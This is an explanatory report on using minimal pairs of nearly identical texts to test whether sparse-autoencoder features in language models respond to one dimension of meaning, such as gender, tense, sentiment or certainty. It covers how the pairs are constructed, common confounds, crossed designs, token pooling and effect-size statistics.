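# Minimal-pair tests of whether interpretability features respond to one dimension of meaning

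## What is a feature, and why test it with pairs of nearly identical texts?

A minimal-pair test checks what a component inside a language model responds to. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as the gender of a pronoun, and compares how strongly the component activates on each. The components are usually "features", which are patterns in the model's internal activity that an algorithm has extracted and people have labelled with a concept such as "female" or "past tense". The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers hope to use features to monitor models and alter their behaviour, both of which require accurate labels.

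### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, several hundred in a small model and thousands in a large one. These numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and run the network on any input.

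A neuron rarely stands for only one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also mention an older example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single meaning can sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because the network reserves them for the most important or frequent concepts.

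The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning its own pattern of weights across many neurons. The directions overlap, so any one neuron takes part in several of them. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. In the smallest case, two concepts share one number, which is positive when the first concept is present and negative when the second is. The positive part recovers the first concept and the negative part recovers the second, except on the rare text that contains both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as the two concepts become rarer, a readout that discards negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while a purely linear readout never explains more than half of the variance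 of either.

A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in both contexts.

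Either way, the single neuron is a poor unit of analysis, so researchers look for directions instead. In this report, a feature is a direction or unit that researchers extract from a model's activations and propose, possibly wrongly, as representing one concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. To undo superposition, Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied them to other language models. The version described below follows *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time.

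Write $x$ for the list of activations at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. This number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from the features that are on:

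$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. In words, the activations are roughly a fixed starting point plus a weighted sum of feature directions. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

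The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since there are more features than neurons, an SAE without the penalty could copy its input, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged.

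A small example shows how the penalty selects features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, their activations at some token are (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 times the third direction, with a total strength of 5. The penalty favours using the third direction alone because the total strength is lower.

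Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. That leaves up to 35% unexplained. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) keep the unexplained part in their calculations as an explicit error term, because the model may be using information that the SAE failed to capture.

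The SAE's training objective includes no term for meaning or for the model's output, so its features are numbered directions without names. Bricken and colleagues also warn that, in theory, a feature could reflect structure in the training texts without being relevant to what the network does.

### Labels from the texts that activate a feature most

To name a feature, researchers usually run many texts through the model and look for what the texts that activate the feature most strongly have in common. Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. For four features, they also asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched a proposed description. It rated texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the description and those with weak activations as less consistent. These ratings check that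 the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present.

A weakness of labelling a feature from its top-activating texts is that people easily find patterns in a few sentences. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia recounted events and began with a date, and those from a sample of novels described characters pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 4 of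 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, and 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept. These rates may not carry over to SAE features, because the study tested neurons and random directions in a single model, but a clear pattern among the top texts is still weak evidence that a label is right.

There is a further problem even when the pattern is real and stable. Suppose the texts that most activate some feature include these (the example is invented):

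- The nurse checked her watch before the night shift.
- She had worked as a nurse in Leeds for eleven years.
- Nurse Adams said she would bring the charts.

One reader labels the feature "female" and another labels it "texts about nurses", and both labels fit every example. If the collection contains few male nurses, reading further down the list will not show which label is better, because the two properties usually occur together in the texts. Gender and occupation are then confounds for each other, meaning that they vary together and either could explain the activation.

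Marks and colleagues built a real case of this kind. They trained a classifier to detect profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The classifier had mostly learned gender, which the training examples could not have revealed because gender and profession always matched in them.

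### Where minimal pairs come from

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. To find out whether two sounds are distinct in a language, they looked for two words with different meanings that differ only in those sounds. "Pat" and "bat" show that *p* and *b* are distinct in English. The rest of the word is the same, so it cannot account for the change in meaning. Mid-20th-century phonologists relied on such minimal pairs to work out the sound systems of unfamiliar languages.

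Researchers later used pairs of sentences to test the grammar of language models. Linzen and colleagues (2016) tested subject-verb agreement, and Marvin and Linzen (2018) tested a few other constructions. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, covering twelve kinds of grammatical phenomenon. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. GPT-2, the best model tested, passed on 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. Those scores are now dated, but the design is still used, and there are similar collections for Chinese and German.

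Minimal pairs are useful largely because influences shared by both sentences cancel out. The probability of a sentence depends on its length and on how common its words are, as well as on its grammar. Warstadt and colleagues therefore generated their sentences from templates, so that the two sentences in a pair have equal length, counted in vocabulary items, and differ in at most one such item. The templates sometimes produced nonsense such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences of a pair are then equally implausible, so a difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Both points can be true, because a valid comparison within each pair does not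 make a narrow set of sentences representative of the language.

A test of a feature adapts this design in two ways. Both texts are usually acceptable and differ in one dimension of meaning, such as gender, sentiment, tense or certainty. The researcher also compares the feature's activations on the two texts, instead of the probabilities used in BLiMP. The difference between the two activations is the feature's response. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this for 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese. They wrote 50 sentences containing each phenomenon and a minimally edited counterpart for each sentence, treating each pair as a small experiment that changes only that phenomenon.

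Paired texts let us distinguish between the candidate labels, which we could not do with the list of top texts. The table shows how the nurse feature would respond if each label were correct.

| If the feature stands for | "The nurse lost her keys" / "The nurse lost his keys" | "The nurse lost her keys" / "The pilot lost her keys" | "She was pleased" / "He was pleased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| female | response | no response | response |
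| nurses | no response | response | no response |
| female nurses | response | response | no response |

The last row shows why a test needs more than one pair. A feature for the combination of the two properties would look like a gender feature if every test sentence were about nurses. The predictions also assume that the edit changes nothing else, and writing such texts takes some care.

### Three questions about one feature

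Labeling a feature "female" implies three claims: that the feature responds to gender, that it responds to nothing else, and that the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues asked similar questions about individual features: whether the feature is on when its context is present, whether the context is present when the feature is on, and whether the feature has an appropriate effect on the model's output. Each claim needs its own evidence, as the pair "She was pleased" and "He was pleased" shows.

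**Does the feature respond to the dimension?** The researcher runs the model on both sentences and compares the feature's activation. The position of the comparison matters. The sentences differ at the first word, so a feature that merely detects the word "she" would respond there. At "pleased" the two inputs are the same word, so any difference in activation must come from information the model has carried forward from the pronoun. One pair is not enough to tell a real response from chance, so a test needs many pairs and a measure of the response's size relative to its spread.

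A feature that fires more on "She was pleased" than on "He was pleased" might also respond to changes other than gender. To check, the researcher keeps the gender fixed and varies other dimensions. "She is pleased" changes the tense, and "She was annoyed" changes the sentiment. A control pair such as "She was pleased" and "She was glad" changes the wording but not the gender, and shows how much the feature's activation varies for reasons unrelated to gender. Selectivity is the degree to which the feature responds to gender and not to other changes, and it is always relative to the changes the researcher tested.

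Activations alone cannot show whether a model uses a feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from sentences in which one person gives something to another. Its SAE produced features that fire selectively when a particular name belongs to the recipient, and the paper remarks that much of the literature would report these as features for that role because of the correlation. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a feature may have a good description in words without the network using it. To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change it while the model runs. Suppose the feature is labelled "female". After "She was pleased with", one would expect a model to give "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word. The researcher can set the feature to zero (ablation) and see whether that preference weakens, or raise the feature while the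 model processes "He was pleased with" (steering) and see whether "her" becomes more likely. If neither change has any effect, "female" may still accurately describe when the feature fires, but the model's preference comes from something else.

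## How do you write two texts that differ in one respect only?

Strictly speaking, no edit changes only one thing, though the predictions about the nurse feature assumed that each one does. Replacing "her" with "his" changes the gender, but also the spelling and possibly how common the word is in the training texts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

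A researcher can keep unwanted changes small and vary them from pair to pair. "King"/"queen", "uncle"/"aunt" and "he"/"she" all change gender, but only the first turns a *k* into a *q*. A feature that responds to all three is unlikely to track first letters. A good test therefore uses several markers for each dimension.

### Templates, edited sentences and generated pairs

Templates give the most control. A template is a sentence with slots, which a program fills from lists of words. The researcher chooses every word, and so knows in advance every difference between the two sentences. *BLiMP* used this method, as does recent work on features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, made from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 other words, with every word in both the singular and the plural. *Large Language Models Share Representations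 of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses templates for gender, number and tense in English, French and German.

Templates, like *BLiMP*, cover a narrow range of sentences. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how much the wording of a template matters. They took seven templates for testing whether a sentiment classifier scores sentences about men and women differently, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", and reworded them in 40 ways that kept the content, such as "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". For 13 of the 40, the result fell into a different category than it had with the original template. Most of the 13 changed from a significant difference in favour of men to no significant difference. If the same holds for features, a response measured with one template may depend on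 that template's wording.

The classifier in that study was built on RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and newer models can be less sensitive to rewording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two commercial models for geographic bias with four rewordings of the original prompt, and neither model showed weaker bias under the original wording alone. But when a rewording reversed the rating scale, one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, refused to rate the intelligence of local people in 61% of cases instead of 10%.

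A second method edits sentences that people wrote. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) does this for Spanish, where changing a noun's gender forces other words to change too. For example, *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("the talented programmer wrote the code") becomes *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The paper's program parses the sentence to find which words depend on the noun, then changes the noun, its article and its adjective. The second *el* stays the same because it belongs to *código*.

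The edited sentences showed a weakness in ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes identified gender from whole-sentence activations more than 90% of the time on the original sentences, but only about 60% of the time once Amini and colleagues added the edited versions. In natural text, the rest of the sentence often indicates the gender, and the edits removed that correlation.

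Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, also start from natural text, but they change only one target word, such as "she" to "he". This simpler edit is easier to automate, but natural sentences often contain a second cue that it leaves unchanged. If only the first word of "She said her husband was late" becomes "He", then "her" either refers to someone else or conflicts with the speaker's new gender. Minimal edits can also read badly. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a film review that, when edited to be positive, praised a "loose collection of intelligible analogies".

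The third method is to have a language model write the pairs. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 pairs for each of several linguistic properties, including tense ("The river flows swiftly" / "The river flowed swiftly") and factuality ("The car is red" / "The car could be red"). This takes little work and gives more variety than templates. But the model did not always put the two sentences of a pair in the same order, so Karwa and Singh had to add instructions to keep the order consistent. Order matters because the response is the difference between the two sentences. If half the pairs run from present to past and half from past to present, the average response is zero even for a feature that tracks tense perfectly.

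Language models are also unreliable at keeping an edit small. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. They nearly always succeeded, but changed far more than they needed to. When told to make the smallest possible change, they usually changed too little and the decision stayed the same. Some studies don't ask for small edits. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) uses model-written posts with the sentiment reversed, and allows changes to tone, framing, emojis, hashtags and sentence structure. Such edits suit a test of whether a classifier can handle varied posts, but in a test of whether a feature responds to sentiment, any of the other changes could cause the response.

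### Gender, sentiment, tense and certainty

Each dimension has its own typical confounds. The table gives a better and a worse pair for four of them (the examples are invented).

| Dimension | Better pair | Worse pair | What else changes in the worse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | "She was pleased" / "He was pleased" | "Nichelle was pleased" / "Scott was pleased" | the ethnicity and age that the name suggests, how common it is, perhaps its number of tokens |
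| Sentiment | "The soup was delicious" / "The soup was disgusting" | "The soup was delicious" / "The soup was overpriced" | the topic, from taste to price |
| Tense | "She is pleased" / "She was pleased" | "They redecorate the flat" / "They redecorated the flat" | the length of the verb, perhaps its number of tokens |
| Certainty | "She was certainly pleased" / "She was possibly pleased" | "She was pleased" / "She was possibly pleased" | the number of words, the position of every later word, the strength of the sentiment |

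**Gender.** Swapping a male first name for a female one can also change the ethnicity the name suggests and the number of tokens it splits into. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, took 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that BERT's tokenizer is more likely to keep White names and male names as a single token. They also put 686 names into questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers misled the model for each name. The patterns of error differed by gender and ethnicity, and also by the number of tokens in the name when gender and ethnicity were held fixed. If the female names in a test split into more tokens than the male names, a feature's response could therefore come from token count rather than gender. An and Rudinger mention that names may also reveal age, but they did not test this.

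Using pronouns instead of names avoids most of these problems. If a test needs names, the researcher can match them for ethnicity, frequency and token count, but has to do so for the model being tested. For example, "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2.

Few pairs of sentiment words are exact opposites. "Delicious" and "overpriced" judge different things, and even "pleased" and "upset" differ in how agitated the person is, as well as in whether the feeling is good or bad. Using several word pairs helps, because "happy"/"unhappy" and "proud"/"ashamed" bring different unintended differences. Sentiment can also come from the whole sentence rather than any one word. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2024) gives the example of a product whose buttons "worked exactly one time before breaking". When asked to reverse the sentiment, ChatGPT negated individual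 words without fully reversing the complaint. A better edit ends the sentence with "worked exactly as described".

For **tense**, the English pair "is"/"was" is close to ideal because both words are short and very common. But a test that uses only this pair cannot distinguish a feature for the past from a feature for the word "was", so the set should also include other verbs, both regular and irregular. The researcher needs to check how these are tokenized, since regular verbs usually become longer in the past tense and some tokenizers will split the longer form. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammatical number, avoids the same tokenization problem by using only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both singular and plural.

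Replacing "certainly" with "possibly" changes a sentence's certainty without changing its word count, as adding "possibly" would. It is harder to avoid weakening the sentiment as well. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports human ratings of words and short phrases on a scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Modal verbs such as "might" and "could" lowered the score of positive words by 0.317 on average and raised that of negative words by 0.238. People reliably notice a difference of about 0.07. "Probably" also weakened positive words consistently. "Certainly" was less predictable, raising the score of "important" by about 0.21 and lowering that of "hope" by about 0.31. So a feature that activates less on "possibly pleased" than on "certainly pleased" could be responding to certainty or to the strength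 of the positive feeling, and no choice of adverb fully rules out the second explanation.

### Crossing the dimensions

A crossed design deals with some of these problems by combining every version of every dimension. Take the sentence "She was certainly pleased with the result" and allow two options in each of four places:

- She / He
- was / is
- certainly / possibly
- pleased / upset

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sentences. For each of the four dimensions (gender, tense, certainty and sentiment), they form 8 pairs that differ in that dimension alone. All 16 sentences contain the words "with the result", so the researcher can compare activations on those words.

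The 8 tense pairs include every combination of the other three dimensions once. If the average activation is higher for "was" than for "is", the difference cannot come from an excess of female or negative sentences among the "was" versions, because both groups contain the same number. Writing $a$ for the feature's activation, the average tense response is

$$T = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{8 pairs}} \bigl(a_{\text{was}} - a_{\text{is}}\bigr)$$

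An average can hide a feature that responds to tense only under certain conditions. Suppose a feature has these activations, whatever the pronoun and the adverb:

| | pleased | upset |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 4 |

The average tense response is 2, because four of the pairs give 4 and the other four give 0. The average response to sentiment, taking "upset" minus "pleased", is also 2. Going by the averages, one might call this a moderate feature for both tense and sentiment. In fact it responds to tense only in negative sentences. Such a dependence of one effect on another is an interaction, and the researcher measures it by splitting the tense pairs by sentiment:

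$$I = T_{\text{upset}} - T_{\text{pleased}} = 4 - 0 = 4$$

The feature would have shown no response to tense if the researcher had written only sentences with "pleased", and it would have looked like an ordinary tense feature if they had used only "upset".

Such interactions do occur in models. Seshadri and colleagues used the template "[person] is [trait]" to measure whether RoBERTa associated character traits more strongly with male or female words. It associated 21.74% of positive traits more strongly with male words, but 66.52% when they changed "is" to "was". They measured the model's predictions, not a single feature, but their result shows that a finding about gender can depend on the tense of the test sentences.

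Crossing also helps with the softening effect of hedges. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, modals shifted positive words by −0.317 and negative words by 0.238. For a measure that runs evenly from negative to positive, these shifts nearly cancel over equal numbers of positive and negative words, averaging about −0.04. SAE features cannot go below zero, so a feature for positive feeling would be off in every "upset" sentence, and nothing would offset its drop on "possibly pleased". The researcher therefore has to look at the certainty pairs for "pleased" and "upset" separately. A feature for certainty should respond in both groups, whereas a feature for positive feeling should respond only with "pleased".

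All 16 sentences still share one frame, so the researcher repeats the design with other sentences and other markers. Each added dimension doubles the number of versions, so four dimensions are easy to cross, but ten would require 1,024 versions of each sentence, many of which would sound odd.

### Control pairs and aligned tokens

Control pairs measure a feature's background variation. A researcher can write them by swapping a neutral word ("The music was calming" / "The music was soothing", from Karwa and Singh) or paraphrasing the sentence.

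Paraphrase controls can produce surprisingly large changes in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero, because a feature near the cut-off can switch off without any relevant change in meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists features that were just above the cut-off for the original text and below it for a paraphrase. One ranked 128th on a sentence in which the band BIGBANG "transcends language" and 155th on a version in which it "surpasses language barriers".

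The size of the control edit also matters. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing the context or the text wrapped around a prompt altered the set of active features more than small local edits did. A full paraphrase is therefore an unfair control for a one-word gender edit, because it would raise the background level of feature change and could make a real response look like noise.

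*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a more closely matched control. Its test edit switches the subject between singular and plural, and its control edit does the same to another word in the same sentence. In an example of this type, "The key to the cabinet" becomes "The keys to the cabinet" in the test and "The key to the cabinets" in the control. Both edits make a singular noun plural, but only the first requires a different verb. A feature that fires for any plural noun would respond to both.

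Control pairs can also reveal faults in a dataset. Karwa and Singh trained a classifier to tell the first sentence of each pair from the second, using the numbers from BERT that best separated them. It was right 50% of the time on unrelated sentences, which is chance, but 70% of the time on synonyms, where it should also have scored at chance. They do not identify a cause, but Gemini may have tended to put the more common word first, as a person might when asked for a synonym. A pattern like that could also inflate the scores for the real properties, such as 94% for tense.

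The two texts of a pair should also line up token by token. If the second text has an extra token before the word "pleased", that word could be token 4 in the first text and token 5 in the second, and a comparison by position would match "pleased" with a different word. Comparing the texts at the same word avoids this, but the word's position still differs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* keeps only examples of equal token length in which corresponding words have the same positions.

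The comparison also has to use activations at or after the edited word. Drechsel and Herbold note that two texts with the same context and different target words give identical activations before the target. In "She was certainly pleased", the activations at "She" and "was" can't depend on whether "certainly" or "possibly" follows, because these models process text from left to right.

Someone then has to read the pairs and check whether the tested dimension changed, whether anything else did, and whether both texts sound natural. Karwa and Singh inspected a sample by hand and judged more than 99% of the pairs acceptable. More demanding edits pass these checks less often. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to edit papers so that their reasoning became unsound. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits had the intended effect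 and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal, so about one in five changed more than necessary. A second language model can check more pairs than people can, but it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the pairs, so people should at least check a sample of its verdicts.

Finally, a feature should be tested on different pairs from the ones used to find it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses different templates and words for selection and testing, so a feature that responds only to particular words or a particular template is likely to fail the test.

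### A worked case: true and false sentences

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applies several of these rules to a different dimension, whether a statement is true. The two sentences in each pair share a subject and a template and differ in one content word, as in "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini records the model's activations at the end of each sentence and subtracts one sentence's activations from the other's.

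To see why subtraction helps, suppose that the activations are a sum of three parts: $u$ for the topic and wording that the sentences share, $v$ for the word that differs, and $w$ for whether the statement is true. Then

$$h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}} = (v_{\text{star}} - v_{\text{planet}}) + (w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{false}})$$

Subtracting cancels the shared part $u$, so it no longer matters that one pair is about astronomy and another about currencies. The difference between "star" and "planet" remains, but it changes from pair to pair, while the difference between true and false should point in much the same direction each time. Vicidomini therefore looks for the direction that accounts for most of the differences over many pairs. The sum is a simplification, since a model may combine topic and truth in ways that subtraction does not undo.

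Both sentences end with a full stop so that their last token is the same, as it is in "She was pleased" and "He was pleased". Without the full stop, the last tokens would be "star" and "planet". Vicidomini tested both versions using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. At the model's input, before any layer has processed the sentence, the AUC should be exactly 0.5. It was 0.5 with the full stop, but without it the average over six models was 0.534, because the difference in the last word affected the measurement.

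Vicidomini also chose to make statements false by swapping a word because inserting "not", as in "The Sun is not a star", makes a statement negative as well as false and adds a token. To study negation separately, Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms, combining true or false with affirmative or negated. A direction found from affirmative sentences alone scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, nearly always ranking the false negated statement above the true one. A direction built from both kinds of sentence scored 0.954 on the negated ones. If the tests had used only affirmative pairs, the first direction would have looked like a general measure of truth.

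Even with these controls, true statements of common facts are more familiar than false ones. "The Sun is a star" surely appears in more texts than "The Sun is a planet", so a direction that separates the two statements could partly reflect how expected the last word is. Adding false statements that people often repeat would help to distinguish truth from familiarity.

### When language ties two dimensions together

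Some dimensions may never vary alone, which would make minimal pairs impossible for them. A standard definition specifies when two concepts can vary independently. In the version that Nguyen and Leng take from earlier work, two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Gender and language meet this condition, because English and French both have words for "man" and "woman".

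Other dimensions can't always be changed on their own. The Spanish word for bridge, *puente*, is always masculine, and no edit can make it feminine without turning it into another word. Amini and colleagues therefore studied only nouns for people and animals, such as *programador*, and their conclusions are limited to those nouns. Even there, the article and the adjective change along with the noun, so a feature that responds may be detecting the word *la*. A researcher can test the feature on *la* before inanimate nouns such as *mesa* ("table"). If it fires there too, it is more likely to represent grammatical gender than women.

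Rare combinations are a milder problem than impossible ones. One of Amini and colleagues' edited sentences is *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"), which is very unlikely but grammatical and easy to understand. They deliberately keep such sentences to separate gender from the topics that usually go with it. However, a feature might respond to the oddness of the sentence. Equally odd sentences that have nothing to do with gender, such as "The table gave birth to 6 babies", would control for this.

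Any level of certainty can be combined with any sentiment, but changing one also shifts the other. The researcher can measure this side effect and check whether it is large enough to explain the feature's response. Suppose people rate "possibly pleased" 0.3 points less positive than "certainly pleased". The researcher then finds two unhedged words that are also 0.3 points apart, perhaps "pleased" and "delighted", and compares the feature's activation on them. If the activation differs as much between these words as between the hedged and unhedged phrases, sentiment alone could account for the result, but if it barely differs, certainty is the better explanation.

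Where no such comparison is possible, a response supports only a label that covers both dimensions, such as "feminine noun with its agreeing words". A feature whose activation stays the same when two tied dimensions change together probably responds to neither, unless the two effects cancel or the feature was off in both texts.

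## How large is a feature's response, and could it be chance?

Running a model on a minimal pair produces an activation for every feature at every token of both texts. To claim that a feature responds to a dimension such as gender, a researcher has to reduce these activations to one number for that feature and dimension, then check how easily chance could have produced it. Researchers usually pool the activations over the tokens of each text, subtract one text's value from its partner's, average the differences over all pairs, and divide by a measure of spread.

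### Pooling over tokens

Pooling replaces the activations on a text's tokens with a single value, usually the maximum, the mean or the value at the last token. The table shows the activations of two invented features on "She was certainly pleased with the result". Neither feature activates on the version with "He".

| Feature | She | was | certainly | pleased | with | the | result | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
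|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A fires only on the word "She", and feature B fires on every token after it. Mean pooling gives both a response of 1. Taking the maximum instead makes A's response three and a half times as large as B's, and using only the last token gives A no response.

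The mean also dilutes brief activations. In a text of 100 tokens, A's activation of 7 would average out to 0.07. The maximum preserves the 7 but discards its position, so the subtraction may compare "She" in one text with "pleased" in the other. Longer texts also have more chances to reach a high maximum. In a test on environmental, social and governance content, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two.

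Only the last token has the whole text before it, so *Follow the Features* (2026) reads SAE features there when choosing training examples for a language model. The resulting model won 2.24% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 1.96% with mean pooling. This difference is too small to favor either method strongly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token beat the maximum in every comparison, but the directions in that study came from last-token activations. The paper attributes the maximum's worse results to this mismatch. SAEs are usually trained on activations from all positions, so the result may not apply to them.

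For SAE features, the order of pooling and encoding also matters. Suppose a feature's encoder gives −5 at one token and +3 at another, before ReLU. Pooling after ReLU gives a mean of 1.5 and a maximum of 3. If the researcher instead averages the model's activations before running the encoder, the result is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature appears inactive. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, found a similar dependence on order. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings on raw activations, but better in all twelve after a small network had processed each token separately.

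*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) sums activations over the text instead of averaging them. It first keeps only the N strongest features at each token, so a feature that always falls just outside the top N scores zero.

When the tokens in a minimal pair are aligned, a simpler option is to compare the feature's activation at one chosen word after the edit, such as "pleased". Whichever rule researchers use, they should fix it before looking at the results, because trying three pooling rules and reporting the best one gives them three chances at a lucky result.

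### A large and a small effect from the same five pairs

After pooling, each pair gives two numbers. Suppose a feature has these activations on five feminine texts and their masculine partners:

| Pair | Feminine | Masculine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.16 | 3.54 | 0.71 |

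The average response is 1. Whether that is a lot depends on the spread we compare it with. Cohen's *d* uses the pooled spread of the two groups of texts:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_f - \bar{a}_m}{\sqrt{(s_f^2 + s_m^2)/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(10 + 12.5)/2}} = 0.30$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ and $\bar{a}_m$ are the mean activations on the feminine and masculine texts, and $s_f$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations. The paired version, $d_z$, divides by the standard deviation of the differences instead, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains:

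$$d_z = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D} = \frac{1}{0.71} = 1.41$$

By the usual convention, an effect size above 0.5 is medium and one above 0.8 is large, so the same ten numbers can count as either a small effect or a large one.

The two versions disagree because the texts in a pair have similar activations. Pair 5 scores 10 in both versions and pair 1 scores 2 and 1, presumably because of something other than gender. That variation inflates $s_f$ and $s_m$ but cancels in the subtraction. With $r$ for the correlation between partners, which is 0.98 here,

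$$s_D^2 = s_f^2 + s_m^2 - 2\,r\,s_f s_m = 10 + 12.5 - 22 = 0.5$$

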